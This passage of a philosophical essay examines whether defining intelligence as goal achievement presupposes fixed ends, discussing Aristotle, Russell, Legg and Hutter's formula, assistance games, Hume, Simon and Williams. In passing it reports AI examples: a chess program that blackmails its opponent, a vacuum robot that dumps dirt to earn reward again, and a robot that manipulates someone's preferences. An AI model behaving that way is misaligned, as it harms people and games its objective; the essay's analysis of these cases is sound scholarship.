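So Russell and Norvig's label, "regression planning", fits Aristotle's description better than it fits the General Problem Solver, the program they credit with implementing it. The program was also much less general than its name suggests. The exercise from Calvin University asks students to invent a problem it cannot solve, with "special honor" for problems the students can solve themselves. The exercise also quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who proposed in 1976 to rename the program the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". But these were failures of search, and they are weak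 evidence about whether Aristotle described deliberation correctly.

### From a procedure to a definition

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell places Aristotle at the start of a line of thinkers about rational action. Antoine Arnauld came next, adding uncertainty in 1662 by proposing that we maximise the expected value of the outcome. A one-in-ten chance of fifty crowns, for example, is worth five. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, the value of an outcome to the person who gets it. This explains why a beggar might sensibly sell a lottery ticket for less than its expected value in money, because the first few thousand crowns would change his life more than the next few thousand. Pierre de Montmort had already noticed in 1713 that rational players in games may have to act at random so that opponents cannot predict their moves.

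In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its axioms. They showed that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then there is a utility function for which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Aristotle says in III.3 that we deliberate where the outcome is unclear, so putting numbers on the uncertainty extends his thought. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's account has nothing closely equivalent to the role he gives the end. His doctor has health in mind before he starts to deliberate, and it explains each thing he does. A utility function summarises a person's whole set of preferences, and that person need never have thought of it. Ruth's figures gave medical training an expected utility of 70, but getting 70 units of utility would not be her purpose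 in training as a doctor.

After quoting Aristotle, Russell adds "That is," and says that an intelligent or rational action is "one that can be expected to achieve one's objectives". He turns Aristotle's description of how people deliberate into a claim about what makes an action intelligent. This inference requires us to assume that deliberation is the whole of intelligence where action is concerned, and that the only test of deliberating well is whether it gets us what we wanted.

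Neither assumption follows from III.3. A juror takes the charge as given and asks only whether the evidence proves it, but that does not mean justice consists in matching evidence to charges, whatever the charges are.

A small change in the quotation makes the step look shorter than it is. In Ross's translation, "They assume the end" refers to the doctor, the orator and the statesman. Russell's essay leaves them out and prints "[We] assume the end", which turns a remark about experts into one about everybody. Some scholars do think Aristotle meant everybody, but they have to argue for that.

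Russell repeated the argument to a much larger audience in *The Biggest Event in Human History*, the first of his 2021 Reith Lectures on BBC Radio 4. He said that humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect our actions to achieve our goals. He called this a widely accepted definition from the 1950s, which AI researchers borrowed and applied to machines, and he quoted Aristotle in support. On this view, perceiving, learning and inventing are part of intelligence because they help us act successfully.

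### Practical wisdom and the drill press

In *2021 BBC Reith Lectures on AI*, McCarty (2021) announced the lecture to Humanist, an online discussion group he edits. An hour later he wrote again to object that Aristotle is talking about practical wisdom and "what is in our power, what we can do". He also asked where the 1950s definition came from, since Russell had given no source, and complained that it excludes many kinds of intelligence that people treasure.

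McCarty's remark needs a small correction, because the words he quotes identify what we can deliberate about, and Aristotle's account of practical wisdom comes three books later. But McCarty's main point is right: Aristotle did not think that all intelligence serves action. He ranked the wisdom of Thales above practical wisdom, and he would not have agreed that learning geometry is intelligent because of what it helps us do.

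Schaffer (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, replied to McCarty with a counterexample. He had used a drill press to make a hole in a piece of wood. The press is a machine, and one can expect its action to achieve the objective of making a hole, so Schaffer asked whether it is intelligent.

Russell has a partial answer, since his definition makes intelligence a matter of degree. His essay counts even thermostats as agents, so he could allow the drill press a very small amount of intelligence. The example is a bigger problem for the phrase "their objectives", because the hole was Schaffer's objective and it is hard to see in what sense it was also the drill press's.

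In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) extends that thought to advanced AI systems. Aristotle holds in the *Physics* that natural things have a source of change within themselves, while artefacts get their organisation from outside. An oak grows by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping in only because people make and use it that way. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts like the bed, with ends that people impose through design, training and deployment.

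Fourie explains their behaviour by what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity: if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. In the same way, a system with a long-term objective and limited resources may have to acquire more. He stresses that this relation between an end and its conditions is "not (yet) a claim about deliberation or practical reason". The same distinction applies to the textbook passage, where the table of the doctor's search records what health requires and a program can trace those requirements backwards. An Aristotelian could accept this and still deny that the program deliberates, arguing that health is not the program's own end.

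Fourie's account fits some cases better than others. Building a house requires materials, but rubbing is only one way to warm a patient, and III.3 allows for several means to an end. When there are alternatives, a given step is useful but not necessary.

### Must a good deliberator have good ends?

Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, name Russell among those who think Aristotle sets no rational requirements on ends. In reply, they cite passages in VI.5 and VI.7 that tie good deliberation to living well and to the best human good. They infer that no one can deliberate well in the service of bad ends, and that Aristotle's view implies "some degree of reasoning about what ends are good or bad". To explain III.3, they say that deliberation finds the actions that constitute an end rather than those that cause it. For example, they say that the doctor's real end is good health, and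 that an orator who manipulates his audience has not achieved good persuasion.

They present this as a model inspired by Aristotle and say it is not a definitive interpretation. Their first point is a strong reply to Russell's inference. Aristotle has a standard for excellent deliberation, and getting what one wanted is not enough to meet it.

The other steps are weaker. A person can aim at good ends without having reasoned about them, and on Moss's reading this is normal, because character supplies them. Deliberation can also be about what causes an end, as well as what constitutes it, since rubbing causes warmth and III.3 itself mentions raising money. The orator is also a doubtful example. Aristotle says in VI.5 that someone who errs on purpose is better at a craft than someone who errs by accident, but worse in practical wisdom. A doctor who deliberately gives too large a dose may know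 more medicine than one who miscounts, and a manipulative orator may be very skilful.

That remark suggests where the inference goes wrong. The examples in III.3 come from crafts, and someone can be good at a craft and put it to bad use. Russell's definition accurately describes that kind of competence, but Aristotle thought living well took something more.

In the white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) complain that many people in AI have an "impoverished conception of intelligence" confined to value-free reasoning about means. By that standard, they write, even a serial killer could show flawless intelligence. They identify this kind of reasoning with what Aristotle called cleverness (*deinotēs*), an essential but subsidiary part of practical reason, and they want a richer conception of intelligence that includes evaluating goals.

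In VI.12 Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to do what leads to the target one has set, and to hit it. This is very close to Russell's definition of intelligence, so it is right to identify the two. Aristotle adds that practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. Ober and Tasioulas say, following Aristotle, that we choose our ends as well as our means. This goes further than the text, because III.2 limits decision to what promotes our ends.

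Russell could reply that he is free to use the word "intelligence" for cleverness, and that the definition's usefulness in AI never depended on Aristotle. A definition in terms of objectives is mathematically precise and applies to agents of any kind. Russell thinks it was a mistake to build machines to fit this definition, because machines, unlike humans, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives. He has proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want. But he calls the definition "perfectly reasonable" for humans, and the Aristotelians dispute that.

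Russell and Norvig disagree less with Aristotle about how to describe a dangerous machine. They imagine a chess program that can act beyond the board and tries to win by blackmailing or hypnotising its opponent. They deny that this would be unintelligent, since winning was the only objective it was given. Aristotle could have called the program clever, but he thought cleverness deserved praise only when it served a fine goal.

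## Does defining intelligence by goal achievement presuppose fixed ends?

Russell's definition does not explain how to compare a machine that wins at chess with a rat that finds food. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the same idea into a formula meant to put people, animals and machines on one scale. It starts from psychologists' definitions, including Robert Sternberg's, which describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life. It condenses these into its own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

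### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees how they fall, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. Nobody tells the agent what the game is about, so it has to discover what brings reward. Its "universal intelligence" is

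Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set E. The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, which they treat as a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule giving the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
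- V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only two environments. Each is a room with a lamp and a woman reading a book. In the bright room reward comes from keeping the lamp on, and in the dark room from keeping it off. Let their shortest programs be 3 and 4 bits long (realistic ones would be far longer), so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/16. A "lamplighter" that always keeps the lamp on earns 1 in the bright room and nothing in the dark one:

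1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.125

A "learner" tries the switch both ways and then does whatever pays. Its experiments cost it a tenth of the reward in each room:

1/8 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 0.9 ≈ 0.169

The learner gets the higher score, which seems right, because the lamplighter can do only one thing. But a third agent might leave the lamp on in both rooms because the woman needs it to read. It would score 0.125, the same as the lamplighter, even if it could tell that the second room rewards darkness. The formula doesn't represent whether the lamp ought to be on. The reward rule is part of *μ*, so each environment has a fixed end, and an agent earns no points for choosing a better one.

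Legg and Hutter use a reward signal because it lets them set any agent any task. If they built a goal into each agent, they could test it on only that goal. They could describe a new goal to an agent in words, but that would exclude dogs and cats, which couldn't understand the description.

Legg and Hutter treat patience the same way. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for eighty rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The explorer trails 36 to 90 after 100 rounds but leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. To say which did better, we have to decide how much early reward matters compared with late reward. Legg and Hutter considered a separate parameter for this but dropped it. They cap the total reward at 1, which leaves that decision to whoever designs the environment.

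The weights also favour some ends over others. The two rooms contain the same lamp and reader and differ only in what brings reward, yet the bright room counts twice as much. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for defining intelligence. Even someone who accepts the principle for facts may wonder why reaching a simple end should count for more than reaching a complicated one. Legg and Hutter could reply that, for the agent, the reward is one more fact to predict. They concede that changing the reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher, and that nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot yet be used to test it.

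### Given, fixed or beyond criticism?

The formula treats ends as given, because the agent's work begins only once an environment has supplied one. Whether those ends are also fixed depends on how we describe them. Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, since it always tries to get as much reward as possible, but flexible in a broader sense. They compare the agent to an animal that always wants treats but has to learn a new trick to get them. An environment could even reward light for a hundred rounds and darkness afterwards. An agent that noticed the change would do well, but the environment, not the agent, would have changed the end.

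The formula leaves ends open to criticism, since someone can use it and still think many of the rewards in E are worthless or wicked. But an agent that reached that conclusion itself and acted on it would score lower.

A related difficulty comes up in an online discussion titled *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals*, where one contributor describes a child working through a standard set of visual puzzles with no interest in them. The informal definition is about ability, and she may have plenty of it. But the formula counts only what an agent does, so a bored child and a baffled one who give the same answers get the same score. Another contributor points out that Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment. That explains the equal scores, but it doesn't make the score a good measure of the bored child's ability. Legg and Hutter admit that an agent with no objective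 might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a student thesis critical of the textbook approach, Guan argues that even a minimal idea of agency requires ends that come from outside the agent, because an agent that could adopt its end directly would have no need to act. This argument confuses adopting an end with achieving it. Ruth can decide this evening to make looking after the sick her end and still need ten years of work to achieve it.

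### Scoring an agent that changes its mind

Suppose two machines have ten days in a valley that sometimes floods. Each can plant 10 trees or build 10 metres of flood wall in a day, and both start with planting trees as their end. The "planter" plants for all ten days. The "reviser" plants for five days, thinks about what it has seen of the river, gives up planting trees as an end, and spends the other five days building a wall.

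| Standard | Planter | Reviser |
|---|---|---|
| The original end (trees) | 100 trees | 50 trees |
| The reviser's later end (wall) | 0 metres | 50 metres |
| Whatever end the machine had that day | 10 good days out of 10 | 10 good days out of 10 |

The reviser did half as well as the planter if we count trees and much better if we count wall, though it seems unfair to mark the planter down for missing an end it never had. Judging each by the end it had that day makes the two equal, but this is too lenient, because a machine that decided every morning to aim at whatever it was about to do anyway would never fail. We also can't tell from any of the three standards whether the reviser was wise to change ends.

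Legg and Hutter's formula can score both machines because it doesn't depend on what ends they have. If the environment rewards trees, the reviser gets half the full score, however good its reasons were. If it rewards houses left standing after a flood, the reviser may score higher. But then the trees and the wall were both means to keeping houses standing, and we have avoided the problem by supplying a further end.

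Russell's definition refers to the agent's own objectives, so planting on day four and building on day seven both count as intelligent. The decision on the evening of day five is harder to classify, because the machine's only objective at that moment was trees, and by that objective it was a mistake to stop planting. (Whether a highly intelligent machine would therefore refuse to change its goal is a separate dispute.) The definition applies before and after a change of end, but the change itself counts as intelligent only if it serves an end the agent already had.

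### A machine that doesn't know what you want

In the usual way of building AI, which Russell calls the "standard model", people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he says that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. He objects that people can seldom state completely and correctly what they want. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum-cleaning robot gets a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

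His alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a parameter *θ* that represents what the person wants. The person knows *θ*, but the robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of *θ* and revises them as it watches the person act.

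Suppose Ruth comes home from a night shift, and her robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants breakfast and a 40 per cent chance that she wants the blinds down and silence. The right choice scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking her subtracts 0.1 because she is tired. If the robot makes breakfast without asking, its expected score is 0.6. If it asks first, it will choose correctly and score 0.9. It should ask as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.4. If it were 95 per cent sure about breakfast, asking could gain at most 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty, so it should not ask. A machine built on the standard model, with breakfast as its objective, would have no reason to ask even if there were no penalty.

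But suppose that Ruth cannot answer and nothing she does could reveal what she wants. Russell points out that the uncertainty then makes no difference to the decision. The robot can average over the possibilities:

Ū(*o*) = Σ P(*θ*) × U(*o*, *θ*)

Here U(*o*, *θ*) is the utility of outcome *o* if *θ* is what she wants, and the sum runs over the possible values of *θ*. Breakfast gets 0.6 and silence 0.4, and the robot will behave exactly like one that was told those values for certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that this equivalence holds only if the machine cannot learn any more about the objective. So the uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only where it could still receive evidence about what she wants.

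Acting on the average can produce an odd compromise. In an example from the paper on cooperative learning, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and *θ*, between 0 and 1, is the relative value the person puts on paperclips. With no evidence, the average *θ* is 1/2. Fifty of each is then worth 50, while 90 of either kind is worth 45, so the robot makes 50 of each, even if the person has no use for paperclips. If the robot first sees her make two staples and concludes that *θ* is below 1/3, the average falls to 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, so it makes only staples.

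The person also has a reason to teach the robot. If her *θ* is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so making two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, while making one of each item would be worth 1. But if she makes one of each and the robot copies that mixture, its work is worth 50 to her. If the robot instead concluded that she strongly preferred staples and made ninety staples, its work would be worth only 45.9.

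Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the robot should not adopt the person's ends as its own. It can learn that someone wants coffee in the morning, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The robot always has the "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", and it is uncertain about a fact, the value of *θ*. It reasons about the person's ends in the way an executor does when she searches a dead man's letters to find out which niece he meant by "my favourite". She is working out what he wanted without asking whether the bequest was a good idea.

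One might object that "what Ruth wants" is a vague end that the robot makes definite by learning more, which is what Wiggins thought most serious deliberation consists in. The objection has some force, because lowering the blinds is part of helping Ruth that morning and is therefore a constitutive means. But the robot is looking for an answer that Ruth already knows, whereas Wiggins's deliberator has nobody to ask what would make a good life.

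Ruth at twenty-seven, with the application form in front of her, does not fit the basic game's assumptions about the human. The 2016 version assumes that the person knows what she wants and that it doesn't change, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes the objective as known to the human and initially unknown to the robot. Russell mentions a variant for people who don't know their own preferences. He lists as open problems how a machine should decide for someone whose preferences change, and how to stop it from changing them to make them easier to satisfy. A robot that talked Ruth into being content with the laboratory would have an easier job than one that helped her through medical school. To explain what was wrong with talking her into it, we would need some view about which ways of changing a person's ends are good, and we can't get that from an account of her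 present preferences.

### Definitions that don't start from success

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objects to treating skill as intelligence, because a programmer can produce skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or giving the system enough practice. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Suppose two trainees in Ruth's laboratory learn to recognise abnormal blood cells and both reach 90 per cent accuracy, one after fifty slides and the other after five thousand. If they started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent at this kind of task. His definition is an improvement for some purposes, but it still takes the task as given, since somebody else decided that abnormal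 cells were worth recognising.

Pei Wang's 1995 definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, describes intelligence as an agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", without mentioning goals. Legg and Hutter think the limit on resources is either superfluous, since every real agent has one, or wrong. They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also wouldn't think a rat with human abilities was more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

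The word "adapt" in Wang's definition needs a standard too. A prisoner who stops wanting to go outside has adapted to her cell, and so has one who digs a tunnel. To say which has adapted better, we need to know what adaptation is for. The end comes from nature if the standard is survival, and from the user if the standard is doing what a user asks. Still, Wang's definition allows for a case that the reward formula does not represent. An agent short of time may have to drop some of its ends, and dropping them could be part of adapting well. The agent would then have changed its ends by reasoning about its situation, but without finding anything wrong with the ones it dropped.

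Guan's own proposal goes further and makes intelligence depend on both a network of motivations and the ability to adapt. This brings ends into the definition, but motivations can adapt for the worse. If Ruth came to want only what her present employer offered, she would be disappointed less often, but few people would call the change intelligent.

Alfred Binet's definition may come closest, of those Legg and Hutter collect, to including the choice of ends. Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, thought that the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense". We would not ordinarily say that someone had good sense if he devoted his life to a worthless aim, however efficiently he pursued it. But it is unclear from Binet's words whether he meant to include judgement about what is worth doing. Legg and Hutter list his definition among those that share their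 perspective, though their reward formula leaves such judgement out.

### Intelligence that evolved with values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues against the separation itself on biological grounds, claiming that intelligence in living things is "inherently value-laden". An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Evolution has equipped it with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject bad actions before natural selection does. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. Higher selectors act further ahead, as when someone sees a thorn bush and walks round it.

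Heylighen bases his argument on the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant without first examining everything. He estimates that a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that listed all its options before consulting its values would never finish the list, so values must direct its attention from the start to the few things that matter. Heylighen concludes that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, and he uses this against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be.

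Legg and Hutter could accept much of this. Their formula gives its highest score to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all possible future interactions, and they say that nobody could build it. They are defining intelligence, while Heylighen's point is about how a real agent could have any. A chess program also needs a way to pick out what is relevant. It does this by preferring positions with more pieces and a safer king, but those preferences all serve the goal of winning, which the programmer chose. So even if an intelligent agent needs many working values, it doesn't follow that it can assess the end they serve.

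Heylighen also distinguishes two ways of having goals. Humans are "autotelic" because they set their own goals by imagining and comparing possible futures. Language models are "allotelic" because their goals come from users, and any goal they form themselves is subordinate to those. In his view, they absorb human values from their training texts, but as acquired preferences with no drive of their own behind them. Even when humans choose goals that nobody gave them, on this account, they compare futures using values that evolution and upbringing have already provided.

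His account fits less easily with the formula's single number for reward. He says an organism's selectors never add up to one overall score. They act locally, often conflict, and take over from one another as circumstances change. For example, a hungry person eats freely and remembers the diet an hour later. For Legg and Hutter's agent, somebody has to combine these considerations into one number before the agent first acts. To test Ruth by their formula, the designer of her environment would have to decide how many of her son's bedtimes one patient is worth, which is a large part of what she is trying to work out.

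## Why have many philosophers held that reason only serves given ends?

David Hume argued in 1739 that reasoning cannot assess ends. Many philosophers and economists trace the instrumental view to him. On this view, we use reason to learn about the world and to find means to our ends, but the ends themselves come from elsewhere. Legg and Hutter leave the choice of ends to whoever designs the environment, and Stuart Russell leaves it to the agent, but none of them argues for Hume's claim.

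*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* argues against the view that reason only serves given ends, but calls it a natural one to reach on reflection, because it is hard to see what could support a practical conclusion except a goal or desire the person already has. If Ruth's mother wants to talk her out of medicine, she can bring up the debt, the night shifts and the chance of failing, but none of this will have any effect unless Ruth already cares about money, her son or her pride.

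### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never move us to act and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. Hume's "passions" include desires and aversions as well as strong emotions.

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the other learns from experience what causes what. Mathematics affects what we do only by helping us reason about causes. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Knowledge of causes affects what we do only if we care about the cause or the effect. Ruth may learn that a certain bus goes to a certain village, but if she has no interest in the village or the ride, she won't take it. The impulse to act, Hume says, "arises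 not from reason, but is only directed by it".

Hume then argues that reason can't restrain us either. To stop a passion, reason would have to produce an opposing impulse, and if it could do that, it could also have moved us to act without help. So what we call a conflict between reason and passion is really a conflict between two passions. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

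Hume also argues that only what can be true or false can conflict with reason. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent things, but passions represent nothing. We can therefore call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or when it leads us to choose means that won't work, and even then the fault is in the belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it's delicious will stop longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't.

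Hume accepts that, on this view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. People quote the second example less often, but it shows that he was not defending selfishness.

Hume's comparison of anger to height is poor. He says that his anger refers to no other object, just as his being over five feet tall doesn't, but people are usually angry with someone about something. A defender of Hume can drop the comparison and say that a desire is about something without being true or false.

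### Two modern statements

Bertrand Russell stated the view plainly in the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954). "Reason", he wrote, means choosing the right means to an end you wish to achieve, and it has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". He complained that opponents of reason wrongly suppose its advocates want it to dictate ends. This defines how he will use the word, and someone could accept his definition while still thinking that we can assess ends by careful thought.

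Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver and won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, held the same view. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that we can use it to work out how to reach a goal but not to choose the goal.

Simon tested this on an extreme case. In a passage that appears in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022), he proposes reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing for a debate. Most of its "facts" are false, especially about who caused Europe's economic troubles. But if we accepted them for the sake of argument, he says, much of the Nazi programme would be consistent with seeking the security and welfare of the German people, and nobody objects to that goal as such. The remaining conflict is over who counts as "we" and whether anything at all may be done to everyone else. Simon sees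 no obvious way to resolve that conflict through better facts and reasoning. He concludes that our main protection against Nazism was that we had different factual beliefs and different values.

The example supports Simon less than he suggests. He says that Hitler decided who counted as "we" based on dubious claims about genetic differences, so part of the value depended on a factual error. But we can easily imagine a Nazi who gave up the biological claims and kept the hatred, and Simon is asking what argument anyone could offer him.

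### The argument from motivation

Hume's first argument can be set out like this:

1. Reasoning by itself produces only beliefs.
2. Beliefs by themselves never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire.
3. Having an end involves being disposed to act for it.
4. So reasoning by itself cannot give anyone an end.

Later philosophers defended the second premise by saying that beliefs and desires have different functions. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. A belief resembles the detective's list, since it ought to fit the world, while a desire is more like the shopper's. Defenders of the premise say that no amount of accurate recording will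 turn a list like the detective's into one like the shopper's.

Hume thought we mistake some desires for reason because they produce so little feeling. He called these desires "calm", and they include benevolence and kindness to children. Suppose Ruth, on a night shift, realises that an old man on the ward is frightened, concludes that she ought to sit with him, and goes. Her conclusion seems to have moved her, but Hume would say that she acted from a calm desire such as benevolence.

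This is plausible about many people on many occasions. But if we apply it to every case, whatever the person tells us, we are counting as a desire whatever moves someone to act, and premise 2 is true by definition. As Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1970, it then no longer rules out that Ruth's reasoning produced the desire. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, would replace the belief-desire model altogether. He thinks rational agents have a distinct capacity to choose for themselves what to do.

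The argument is also only about what can move us. Ruth's judgment on Sunday that rivalry with her sister was a poor reason to study medicine could have been correct even though she posted the application on Monday. To deny that it could be correct, a Humean needs the separate argument about truth, which assumes that reason only discovers what is true or false. Philosophers who think reason also weighs considerations for and against an action reject that assumption.

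### The regress

Simon had a different argument. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, opens with a passage in which Simon says that reasoning about action has to start from two kinds of premise, "should's" and "is's", meaning values to achieve and facts about the world. If we try to justify these by logic, we only arrive at more "should's" and "is's" that we have simply assumed. For ends, the argument runs:

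1. To assess an end, a person needs a standard.
2. That standard is itself one of the person's ends.
3. To assess the standard, the person needs another standard, and so on.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of assessments.
5. So any assessment of ends relies on some end that the person has not assessed.

The conclusion is probably true, and Aristotle would have accepted something close to it. But it is weaker than it looks. It shows that each assessment takes some end for granted, and it does not follow that some end is safe from every assessment. On Tuesday Ruth might judge her ambition by her wish to be a good mother. On Thursday she might wonder whether being a good mother has become an excuse for avoiding risk, and judge that by her wish to lead a useful life. She takes something for granted on both days, but she need not take the same thing for granted. (Whether checking ends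 against one another improves them, or only makes them consistent, is a further question.)

Simon's wording suggests another difficulty, since he says the regress affects facts as well as values. If the regress shows that reason cannot help us choose our ends, it should also show that reason cannot help us decide what to believe, and hardly anyone accepts that.

A defender can reply that observation stops the regress for facts in much the same way for everyone. If Ruth and a colleague disagree about a blood sample, they can look down the same microscope, but they have nothing comparable to look at when they disagree about whether a quiet life is better than a distinguished one. This seems to me the most persuasive argument for the instrumental view, and it depends more on the lack of an agreed way to check ends than on the regress.

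### From "is" to "ought"

Later in the *Treatise*, Hume remarks that writers on morality pass from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Many people have since built an argument about ends on this remark:

1. Reason establishes only what is the case.
2. No "ought" follows from premises that state only what is the case.
3. To criticise an end is to say that someone ought not to have it.
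4. So reason alone cannot criticise an end.

Anyone who believes there are truths about what we have reason to want will deny the first premise, because they think reason can discover what ought to be as well as what is. The argument gives them no new reason to change their minds.

The second premise is much safer, but it supports less than people think. Charles Pigden, a philosopher of logic and ethics, pointed out that no substantial conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that never mention hedgehogs, yet nobody infers from this that hedgehogs are beyond the reach of reason. Likewise, if Ruth already accepts that she ought not to study for six years out of spite, she can validly reason from that to a criticism of her plan.

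Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, attacks the sharp division between facts and values on which such arguments depend. He chose economics as his main case because economists advise governments and have argued for decades about whether anyone can discuss ends rationally. One of his examples is the word "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel both describes his behaviour and criticises him, and the two are hard to separate. A Humean can answer that someone may know exactly which acts people call cruel and still not care. That may be so, but this reply goes back to the argument about motivation.

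The argument is also a problem for the instrumental view. "Ruth wants to be a doctor" and "she can't be one without passing the test" are both statements of fact. If no "ought" follows from statements of fact, it doesn't follow that she ought to take the test. The blog post *Korsgaard on Instrumental Rationality* (Atheist Ethicist, 2018) attributes this objection to Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher.

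### Starting from what a person already cares about

The most careful modern version of Hume's position is a claim about reasons for action. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) starts with a crude model in which a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of his desires. He then improves this model, which he calls "sub-Humean" because he thinks Hume's own view was more complex.

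Williams's first correction deals with mistakes. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. Someone may also have a reason that he doesn't know about, because he is ignorant of a relevant fact.

Williams then widens the starting point of deliberation to a person's whole "subjective motivational set", or *S*. Besides desires in the ordinary sense, *S* includes loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, none of which has to be selfish. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from *S* could lead them to do it.

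Williams counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation. Ruth might look for the most convenient or pleasant way of getting what she wants. She might find that she can satisfy two desires by putting one off, say by applying when her son starts school. If two of her desires can't be reconciled, she can ask which matters more to her, without measuring both on one scale. She can also look for constitutive solutions, which means working out what would count as getting what she wants. Williams's example is deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, which is very close to Wiggins's example.

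Deliberation can also involve imagination. Ruth might picture a week as a junior doctor, hour by hour, and lose her wish to be one, or picture a village practice and find that she wants it. So deliberation can remove things from *S* and add things to it. Williams even says that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He also says that some notions of rationality are not purely means–end, which Bertrand Russell would not have said.

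Williams rejects "external" reasons, which a person would have whatever is in his *S*. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Could he still have a reason to enlist?

Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that it would then help explain the action. If Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, that belief could explain his enlisting, but to acquire it he would also have to acquire a new motivation. Someone who believes in external reasons has to say that Owen would acquire this motivation by deliberating correctly, whatever he cared about at the start, and not just because his family's speeches worked on him. Williams objects that this leaves Owen with no existing motivation to deliberate from. If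 one of his existing motivations would lead him to enlist, the reason is internal.

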